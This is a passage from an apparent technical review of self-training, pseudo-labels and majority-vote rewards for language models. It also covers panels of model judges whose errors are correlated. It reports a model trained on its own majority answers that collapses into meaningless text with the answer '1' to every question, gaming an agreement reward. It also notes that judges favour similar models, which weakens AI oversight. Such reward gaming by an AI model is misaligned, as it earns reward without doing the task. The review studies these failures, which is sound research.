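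Their experiments with rotated images of digits support this. Accuracy was 84% with definite labels and regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. It was 46% without regularisation and 44% with probabilities as labels. Arazo and colleagues got better results from probabilities than from definite labels, but they added a training term that pushes each prediction towards a single class, which has a similar effect to rounding.

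### Conditions under which self-training works

The proofs for self-training, like those for combining sources, need a good enough start. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, consider a model trained to match its pseudo-labels and to give the same answer to neighbouring items, meaning items that small changes, such as a shift or a flip of a photo, can turn into nearly the same thing. They make three assumptions:

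- The first model mislabels less than a third of the items in every class.
- Any small group of items in a class has many neighbours in that class. The neighbourhood must be more than three times as large as the group.
- Very few items have neighbours in a different class. Call the share that do μ.

Under these assumptions, the best-fitting new model satisfies

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

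Here c is either the factor by which neighbourhoods are larger than their groups or 1 divided by the largest share of mistakes in any class, whichever is smaller. If the first model mislabels 10% of every class and neighbourhoods are six times as large as their groups, c is 6, and the error falls from 10% to at most 4% plus 2.4μ. If c were 3, the formula would not guarantee any improvement.

The proof relies on the correctly labelled neighbours of the mistakes. A model that copies a group of wrong labels must also mislabel the group's neighbours. Unless the group is very small, its correctly labelled neighbours outnumber its wrong labels, so a model that copies the mistakes disagrees with more labels than one that corrects them.

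This fails when mistakes are isolated from the rest of their class. Suppose a set of animal photos includes one rare breed of dog that looks like no other dog in the set, and the first model labels every photo of it as a cat. None of these photos has a correctly labelled neighbour, so self-training cannot correct them. The example without a gap violates the third assumption instead, because items just below and just above 5 are neighbours but belong to different classes.

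Wei and colleagues tested the second assumption on pictures from an image generator. Typical misclassified pictures were close to correctly classified pictures that the generator could produce, but much further from any picture in a training set of 100,000. The assumption therefore concerns all possible items, not just those in the training set. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem to cases where some mistakes matter more than others, but its proof still requires the first model's error to be small.

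### When the data change gradually

Self-training can also help a model keep up with changing data, provided that they change in small steps. Kumar and colleagues consider a linear classifier that retrains on its own pseudo-labels after each step. They assume that each class keeps its share of the items, that some linear classifier does well at every stage, and that no item moves by more than ρ in a step. The model tries to keep items at a distance of at least 1/R from its boundary, and ρ must be smaller than this. Their bound is

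new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + two smaller terms,

where loss is a measure of error that also counts near misses. One of the smaller terms is the loss of the best possible classifier, and the other shrinks as the number of unlabelled items grows.

If items move by half the distance 1/R, the first factor is 4. Without the smaller terms, a 1% loss could then grow to 4%, 16% and 64% over three steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, so the risk is not only due to a loose bound. Even if the data do not change, a single round of self-training can double the loss.

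The method still worked well on real photos. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to classify the gender of high school seniors in portraits from 1905 to 1935, then tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973.

| Method | Accuracy on the newest portraits |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75% |
| Self-training on the newest portraits only | 77% |
| Self-training on all the unlabelled portraits at once | 79% |
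| Self-training on one period after another | 84% |

For gradual self-training to work, the items themselves have to change gradually. In another test, Kumar and colleagues started with upright digits and gradually added more digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The mixture changed slowly, but each new digit was very different from the upright ones. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% from self-training directly on the rotated digits.

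### Groups that start ahead gain more

A good average result can hide losses for some groups. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found that groups with higher accuracy before self-training tended to gain more from it, while groups with low accuracy sometimes lost. They measure this with a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all true labels − accuracy before).

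If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and training with every true label would give 90%, the benefit ratio is 50%. A negative ratio means the extra unlabelled data lowered the group's accuracy.

In one test, Zhu and colleagues trained a model to recognise toxic online comments from 400 labelled examples. They divided the comments into eight groups by toxicity and the race mentioned. The benefit ratios ranged from 29% for non-toxic comments mentioning white people to −14% for non-toxic comments mentioning Latino people, and three groups lost accuracy. With 800 labels and equal numbers from each group, no group lost accuracy, and the ratios ranged from 4% to 25%.

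Their theory traces the difference to the first model. The bound on a group's final error includes the share of wrong labels the first model introduces, and adding unlabelled items does not remove that part. The loop for combining sources can produce a similar difference. In Gao and Zhou's crowd, workers who were good at common items gained enough weight to decide the rare ones.

### Confidence thresholds

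The most common defence is to use a pseudo-label only if the model gives it a high probability, such as 95%. In the example with a gap, suppose that the model ignores items within one unit of the boundary when it retrains. A boundary that starts at 3.0 is no longer stuck, because the items between 2 and 4 drop out and the remaining labels are all correct. Any boundary from 3 to 5 now fits those labels without a penalty. If the model chooses the middle of that range, it moves to 4 and labels every item correctly.

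When there is no gap, the same threshold makes the pseudo-labels more accurate but does not improve the model. With the boundary at 3.5, the model drops the items between 2.5 and 4.5, and the share of wrong pseudo-labels falls from 15% to 6%. But the remaining labels are still balanced around 3.5, so the boundary does not move.

Thresholds also remove correct labels. *MTSSL* (2026) shows for a simple model that raising the threshold reduces both correct and wrong pseudo-labels. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) notes that a very cautious threshold may select mostly easy examples, which add little new information. In tests on photos of 100 kinds of object, *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (2026) found that a moderate threshold improved results, while a very high one left the model with too few pseudo-labels.

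Earlier methods differed mainly in how they set the confidence threshold. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists three well-known methods. FixMatch uses one fixed threshold, FlexMatch sets a different one for each class, and FreeMatch adjusts its thresholds during training. In much of the work since 2025, researchers question whether confidence is a good enough guide.

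*When Confidence Fails* (2025) studied models that label every pixel in an image. With fewer labelled images, the models became overconfident and threshold methods accepted many more false labels, so the filter worked worst when the model most needed it. *CoVar* (2026) points out that predictions with the same top probability can differ in how the rest is spread. For example, one prediction might give "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while another gives "cat" 60% and spreads the other 40% over eight other animals. "Cat" has a strong rival only in the first case, but a threshold treats both the same.

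Correcting pseudo-labels instead of discarding them is not reliable either. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* reports that a learned correction on its own did not improve a model that already adjusted its thresholds, and could make it worse. The best results came from combining correction with a better choice of which items to use.

Pseudo-labels can also distort later research. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls the theoretical case for confidence thresholds heuristic. It derives the exact bias that a threshold causes when researchers use pseudo-labels in a regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on another.

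None of these filters adds evidence from outside the model beyond the original labelled examples. The same concern applies to language models that learn from agreement among their own answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

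## What happens when a language model is trained on its own majority answers?

A language model usually gives varying answers if it gets the same question several times, because it picks each word partly at random. One model can therefore hold a vote among its own answers, and the winning answer can serve as a pseudo-label. Two methods from 2025 use such votes in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. Zuo and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, introduced Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which applies the same idea to ordinary training questions. It works like this:

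1. Take 16 maths questions and have the model write 32 solutions to each.
2. For each question, find the most common final answer.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with new questions and the updated model.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions to a question give the answer 12 and the rest give 15. The majority answer is 12, so the average reward is 20/32, or 0.625. In the simplest version, the update pushes each solution's probability up or down according to its reward minus this average, which is +0.375 for solutions that answer 12 and −0.625 for those that answer 15. If the right answer is 15, the update makes correct solutions less likely. If all 32 solutions agree, every push is zero and the question has no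 further effect on the model.

The 32 solutions are the sources here, and the majority answer is the combined answer. Each update tends to make the next set of solutions agree more.

### How much the method gains

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on three sets of questions and tested it on three maths contests outside the training data. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each training set. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 from past papers of the AIME, a US school contest, SRT did about as well as training with the true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its final accuracy was 75% of that from training with the true answers.

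Results vary a lot between models. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running TTRL with five models on six tests. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 cases and fell in seven, and training collapsed before the end in three of those seven. On 1,351 maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, a general model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, which is about the score from always choosing the same one of ten options. A maths model of the same size rose from 55.2% to 65.9%.

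### The same answer to every question

On DAPO, SRT's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, then fell steeply while the reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to each question with meaningless text and the final answer 1.

The reward measures only agreement, so a model that always answers 1 gets the maximum reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving every question the same answer is therefore optimal under SRT. They expect a model to start doing this when learning to agree is easier than learning to solve the problems. In support of this, their model did not collapse when they trained it on only the easiest third of DAPO, even after three passes through the questions.

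Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, saw the same pattern with several models and 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose early and then dropped sharply, while the number of different final answers in each batch shrank until the model gave the same answer batch after batch. They think this happens because the vote decides which answer earns a reward, and the update then makes the words of that answer more likely, so the model can gain reward without improving its reasoning.

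Their remedy leaves the final answer out of the update and changes only the reasoning before it, and training stayed stable. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on nine tests was 29.5% before training, 41.4% with majority voting at its best point, 43.3% with the new method and 43.9% with true answers. The new method also uses a softer reward, equal to the share of solutions that give the same answer, and extra comparisons between solutions, so we can't credit all of the improvement to leaving out the answer.

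Shafayat and colleagues found a simpler way to avoid the collapse, which was to use the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. Accuracy was similar to SRT's, and training was much more stable. With fixed labels, a model that always answers 1 earns a reward only on questions where the original majority answer was 1. Some of the labels are wrong, but they don't change to match the model's new mistakes.

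### A wrong majority and an unlucky sample

The vote can choose a wrong answer for two reasons, which Wang and colleagues separate. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the sample may happen to favour an answer that the model gives less often. For a question with two possible answers, they write the chance of a wrong label as

U = B + (1 − 2B) × V.

When a language model is trained on its own majority answers, each training label is the answer that appears most often among several outputs sampled from the model. Sampling more outputs makes the label more likely to match the model's most common answer. This reduces errors when that answer is right, but makes a wrong label more likely when it is wrong.

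If the model gives the right answer with probability ρ, V is at most e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²) for m samples. This limit is cautious. Here are the exact chances of a wrong label for two questions:

| Solutions in the vote | Model is right 70% of the time | Model is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 31 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 63 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

If 80 of 100 questions are like the first and 20 are like the second, a vote over 15 solutions per question gets about 23 labels wrong on average. With 63 solutions, it gets 20 wrong, and no number of solutions will bring the average below 20. Wang and colleagues conclude, much as Gorbett and colleagues do, that you generally can't tell from the answers alone which majorities are wrong.

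Sampling more solutions per question (16, 32 and 64 were tried) made training on a real contest steadier. In another run, a small model with an initial accuracy of 0.8% trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Nearly all the labels were wrong throughout. The share of solutions that agreed with the majority still climbed towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

This analysis assumes the model stays fixed during voting. Training then changes ρ, so a question can move from the first column of the table to the second.

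### How the right answer disappears from the vote

Suppose 45% of a model's solutions to a question are right and the others all give the same wrong answer. In a majority vote of 31 sampled solutions, the right answer wins about 29% of the time. When it loses, training on the majority answer makes right solutions rarer, so the right answer is more likely to lose the next vote. After a few losses, the sample may contain no right solutions for training to reward.

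Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this for each question separately. They use the term "extinction window" for the early period when the right answer can still become the majority answer. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, right answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the majority answers were still changing often, and 3.3% after the majority answers had settled. When accuracy on a question fell, it rarely recovered.

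Lin and colleagues measured the damage by comparing accuracy on each question in the first three checkpoints with accuracy in the last five. They call a question learned if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%, and degraded if accuracy started at 50% or more and fell by more than 20 percentage points. Across three models and two tests, 0.7% of questions were learned and 21.6% were degraded. The models got another 44.5% right from the start and kept getting them right.

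The 31-to-1 ratio exaggerates the imbalance, since a question that rises from 20% to 90% doesn't count as learned, while one that falls from 75% to 50% counts as degraded. The total also hides large differences between models. On MATH-500, the results were:

| Model | Learned | Degraded | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
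| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Llama's results on this test account for almost four-fifths of all the degraded cases, and they are hard to reconcile with its overall accuracy. Its degraded questions lost 63 points on average. Even if every other question ended as high as its category allows, the model would get only about 45% right. Lin and colleagues report 52.1%, so at least one of the reported figures can't be correct for the finished model.

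Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 with majority-vote labels. After training, it still solved about 90% of the questions that its first votes had got right, along with some others. Lin and colleagues found much more damage. Some right answers disappeared in both studies, but how many are lost is uncertain.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The results so far describe each question separately, but a training update adds up the pushes from many questions and applies the total to the whole model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this total matters more than any single label. When a model trains on 64 to 128 questions at a time, a question's own push accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and nearly all the rest comes from the other questions.

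Think of an update as an arrow that shows which way training moves the model's internal settings. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote arrow into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × true-answer update + misdirection.

The first part points exactly where training on the true answers would point. If β is 0.1, it is 10% shorter, which is similar to training with a slightly smaller step. The second part is at right angles to the first and pulls the model off course. Let R be its length divided by the length of the true-answer update. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is then

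(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²).

A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

R depends on whether the errors on different questions pull the same way. Wrong labels that pull in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The pushes from true answers share a direction, and in a large batch their total grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. Wilson and colleagues' formula gives the following angles if 30% of labels are wrong, β is zero, each error is as long as a true push, and the true pushes have an average cosine of 0.02 with each other, close to the measured value:

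| Questions in the batch | Errors pull in unrelated directions | Errors share a direction as strongly as true pushes do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26° | 26° |
| 256 | 13° | 19° |
| 1,000 | 7° | 18° |
| 10,000 | 2° | 17° |

With unrelated errors, the angle shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. With shared errors, it never falls below about 17°.

To see which column describes real models, Wilson and colleagues scored the same solutions twice, once with majority answers and once with true answers. For each of five models, the estimated cosine between the two resulting updates for a very large batch was 1 within the margin of error. The updates caused by errors on different questions had almost nothing in common, no more than updates from random rewards. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still favoured the right answer on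 82% of them.

A second test changed the true rewards on purpose. Wilson and colleagues flipped some of them at random, so that a right solution earned 0 or a wrong one earned 1. They then flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest right solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right. The table shows the estimated cosine with the true-answer update:

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
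|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error, and the 30% result for random flips was too noisy to have a confidence interval. At 20%, the confidence intervals were 0.97 to 1.06 for random flips and 0.25 to 0.32 for flips by length. At 30%, the rule turned the update away from the true direction.

Random flips do little harm because right solutions still get a higher average reward. With 30% of rewards flipped, a right solution gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The gap is 0.4 instead of 1, so the update is smaller but in the same direction.

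A wrong majority answer is a harsher test, because it rewards wrong solutions and penalises all the right ones on that question. The direct comparison of updates is therefore better evidence about majority voting than the flips, but it leaves out questions on which the model's solutions were all right or all wrong. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B, the estimated cosine for a large batch was still close to 1, but the misdirection in the actual batch of 256 questions rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the true-answer update.

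### Sharpening and learning

Even with nearly the same direction at each step, the two kinds of training gave different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each kind of label for 20 steps and then tested it on MATH-500. They measured the accuracy of a single answer and of a majority vote among 64:

| Training labels | Gain for a single answer | Gain for a majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
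| Majority answers | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training the model on its own majority answers mostly taught it to give in one attempt the answer that a vote over several attempts would have found. Researchers call this sharpening. Training on true answers also improved the accuracy of the vote itself by nearly ten points.

Some of the gain from majority answers came from questions where the majority had been wrong, though. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest questions. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. These questions were not in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions. Lin and colleagues may have found very little learning partly because they counted only questions that started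 below 15%.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The experiments differ in how many questions they combine and how often they repeat them:

| Experiment | Questions per update | Passes through the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, collapse on DAPO | 16 | Accuracy peaked during the first pass |
| Lin and colleagues, TTRL | 8 | 30 to 60 |
| Wang and colleagues, TTRL | 16 to 32 | 40 to 240 |
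| Wilson and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 128 | About a quarter of one pass |

Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared direction of the true pushes begins to dominate when a batch has about 37 to 50 questions. The other experiments used smaller batches. Small batches alone would do limited harm if each one contained new questions, because scattered errors can also cancel across successive updates. But when questions repeat and the model has settled on a wrong answer to one of them, each pass pushes it the same way, and the error adds up over 30 passes. Wilson and colleagues expect their result to fail in this situation, so the damage that Lin and colleagues found doesn't contradict it.

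Repetition can't explain the collapse on DAPO, because accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, before the model had seen all 17,398 once. Repeating a small set also doesn't always cause a collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon gave a consistent answer to each question, the training updates shrank, and accuracy stayed high. Wang and colleagues also trained on 30 questions, from AIME 2025, but their model was almost always wrong to begin with.

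The DAPO collapse fits the other half of Wilson and colleagues' argument. The growing habit of answering 1 is an error that all questions share, like the rule based on length, so larger batches can't cancel it. Wilson and colleagues' measurements cover the early part of training, when mistakes are still specific to each question. Their run used 6,656 questions, about as many as Shafayat and colleagues' model had been trained on when its accuracy began to level off. They also report that the model's outputs became much more random after step 15, and that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. These may be early signs of the same collapse, but the run was too short to show it.

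The findings on frozen labels seem to conflict more directly. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's solutions with the original model's majority answers. These frozen labels were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model (33% against 35%), but the useful part of the update they produced was 63% as long as the update from true answers, compared with 98% for current labels. Wilson and colleagues conclude that labels should come from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen labels did about as well and kept training stable. Both can be right, because Wilson and colleagues measured a single step and Shafayat and colleagues followed whole training runs. Current labels may give a better next step while making a later collapse more likely.

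A longer experiment could settle much of this. It would train the same model with large batches for several hundred steps, once on new questions throughout and once on a small repeated set, and regularly measure how much the errors on different questions push the model in the same direction. A matching run on the true answers would show how many questions get worse even with perfect labels. If Wilson and colleagues are right, the errors should begin to do this before accuracy falls. If accuracy collapsed while the errors still pushed in unrelated directions, their explanation would be wrong.

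## Can a panel of language models grade its own members?

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, because human ratings are slow and expensive. Any single model judge has biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, so many evaluations average the scores of several models. Some recent methods instead give more weight to judges that agree with the panel's combined ranking or are consistent with themselves, since they have no human ratings to compare against. Each judge is a source here, and the panel's ranking is the combined answer. One might hope that different models make different mistakes.

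### A jury that learns its own weights

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, built a method called BT-σ for judges that compare two texts at a time. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking, in which every text i has a hidden quality score s_i. BT-σ adds a number σ_k for each judge k:

probability that judge k picks i over j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k)).

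Suppose one summary's quality score is 1 point higher than another's. A judge with σ = 0.5 should pick the better summary 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 should pick it 62% of the time. If σ is very large, the probability is close to 50%.

The method works like this:

1. Each judge compares every pair of texts in both orders and gives a probability that one is better. Averaging over the two orders cancels any preference for the text that comes first.
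2. A computer starts from random values of s and σ and adjusts them all together until they make the judges' probabilities as likely as possible.

In the final solution, each judge's influence on the quality scores is proportional to 1/σ. The ranking depends on these weights, and each weight depends on how well the judge fits the ranking, so the feedback loop occurs within a single calculation.

Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ with eight small open models as judges on SummEval, which has 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles, and human ratings of them. The correlation between a judge's weight and how well its own ranking matched the human one was 0.72. On a set of chatbot replies, it was 0.67. These figures are uncertain because there were only eight judges, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.72 runs from about 0.04 to 0.95.

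The weighted jury's ranking of the summaries correlated at 0.505 with the human ratings, compared with 0.452 for averaging the judges' probabilities and 0.494 for the Bradley-Terry model without weights. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. The weighted jury only matched its best member, but nobody could have identified that member without human ratings.

The judges' weights correlate more strongly with their consistency than with their accuracy. A judge is inconsistent if it picks A over B and B over C, but C over A. The correlation between a judge's weight and its consistency was 0.90 on the summaries and 0.93 on the chatbot replies.

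### Ratings and trust scores

Other methods use ratings instead of comparisons. In *AGORA* (2026), Ahn estimates how steeply each judge's ratings rise with an item's hidden quality, and gives more weight to judges whose ratings rise more steeply. On a five-point scale, this method has five numbers to estimate per judge, while Dawid and Skene's has 20, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred items. Ahn proves that the method's advantage over a plain average grows as the judges differ more in reliability. The proof assumes that the judges' ratings are independent once the item's quality is fixed.

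Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have models judge each other's answers against a written list of values, such as kindness. Each judge i divides its trust among the models according to how often it picks their answers, giving a share T_ij to model j. The score of model j is then

t_j = the sum over all judges i of t_i × T_ij,

so a judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. The calculation starts with equal scores and repeats until they settle. It relies on the idea that a model that shows a value is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues expect this to hold for kindness, but perhaps not for plain speaking.

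This rule can favour a group of similar models. Suppose A and B each give 45% of their trust to A, 45% to B and 10% to C, while C divides its trust equally among all three. A plain average gives C 18% of the trust. The weighted score gives it 13%, because A and B both rate C low and their ratings get more weight.

The method did well on a test with known answers. Fifteen models judged each other's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without seeing the answer key. The resulting scores put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order.

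### Models often make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

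Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers, which gave weaker models too much credit and stronger ones too little. For example, suppose the model used as the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, including two that the judge gets wrong. If it matches the judge on 60% of the 18 questions that both get wrong, it scores about 69. A stronger model that is right on 90, including 12 that the judge gets wrong, scores about 83 with the same 60% match rate. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 14.

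Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Every judge gave higher marks to more similar models, and the link remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

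### How many votes a panel is worth

If every pair of judges has the same error correlation φ, then k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a φ of 0.39 for nine models from seven companies, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. Having the judges reason step by step before answering made it worse, raising φ to 0.46.

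Kohli's tests asked how two sentences relate (MNLI and SNLI), which of two explanations fits a story (AlphaNLI) and which of two chatbot answers is better (RewardBench). On the first three, the truth is the majority answer of 100 people. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
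| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on human labels | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction if errors were independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Even weighting each judge by its measured accuracy barely changed the result. On MNLI, when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

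Larger panels add little. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth about two independent votes on the same kinds of question. In their search for better panels of five or seven judges, replacing one or two members made the panels' errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Agreement scores would tend to favour keeping the original members, since strong judges that duplicate each other often match the panel.

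A panel can still be useful when its votes overlap. The 21 judge set-ups in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every single judge. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

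Weighting the models' answers cannot produce the right one when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them were wrong on 5.2% of questions. A statistical model based on the correlations between their errors predicted only 2.3%.

Choosing judges from different companies reduces the overlap between them only a little. Kohli's three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%), and with another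 kind of probe it was slightly higher. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the dependence between model judges to overlapping training data, shared designs and reused prompts, which don't divide models into separate groups. Counting related models as one vote helped when six of Berti-Equille's 13 agents used the same language model, but it would miss much of this overlap.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

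Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared model judges with people on questions about daily life in eight Indian languages. Five models and three human raters scored the same 1,182 answers for task quality (whether the answer did what the question asked), for acceptable language and for made-up content. Mukherjee and colleagues count only task quality as having a checkable answer. The table gives the average correlation between two raters:

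| | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

In the last two rows, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed much less with the people. Someone who saw only the first column would have no reason to suspect this gap.

Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the scores of several judges and compared the result with the average of two human raters. They report the results as angles, which correspond to roughly these correlations:

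| | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Made-up content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging helps because it removes the quirks of individual judges and leaves the pattern that all their scores share. Adding judges brings the panel closer to that pattern rather than to the human ratings. On the two subjective measures, the shared pattern's correlation with the human scores was only slightly above 0.4. Even so, an unlimited panel would come close to a single human rater.

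The shared pattern matched the human scores much less closely on a second set of questions, which asked for medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The correlation was between about 0.07 and 0.19. The human scores themselves may explain part of that gap. The dataset merges 15 raters into one pool, so nobody can check how well they agreed with each other.

### Whose ratings count as the truth?

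A model judge's agreement with human ratings also depends on who gave the ratings. SummEval has two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries, one from three experts and one from five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that a single model judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A judge 64 times smaller had correlations of 0.13 and 0.03, so the larger judge agreed much more with the experts, while the two agreed about equally with the crowdworkers.

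Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't rating at random. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. Narayanan can't say why the two groups differ. They worked under different conditions, since the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating. Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ on the same dataset, so the correlation of 0.72 between weight and performance also depends on whose ratings are treated as the truth.

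Averaging human ratings can hide disagreement too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree, model judges often seem to match or beat them if compared with their pooled labels. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same effect on task quality, where comparing the models with the average of three raters raised their correlation from 0.42 to 0.52. That would have put them above the 0.47 correlation between two people.

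Questions of taste or value may have no single right answer. Suppose that on every item, 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other. If the majority's choice counts as the truth, a judge that always picks it has a reliability of 1, while a person chosen at random has a reliability of 0.6. Log-odds weights would then give the judge infinite weight and the person 0.41, so the minority's view would disappear from the combined answer. Li, Yu and Li instead compare the panel's votes with the distribution of human answers, so a panel should split 60 to 40 when people do. By that standard, their 32 judges were about as accurate as two to four people chosen at random.

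EigenBench uses the models' own consensus as its target. That is a reasonable way to describe what a group of models values, but the GPQA result doesn't show that such a consensus would match human values, because models can work out the answers to science questions independently. If the aim is to match people's preferences, some human ratings may help more than extra judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight models was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences.

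### Independent noise and shared bias

The same reliabilities can lead to opposite results. Suppose five judges each compare two answers. Two of them are right 75% of the time and make independent errors, and the other three are right 60% of the time. The share of comparisons that the panel gets right depends on why the three weaker judges make mistakes:

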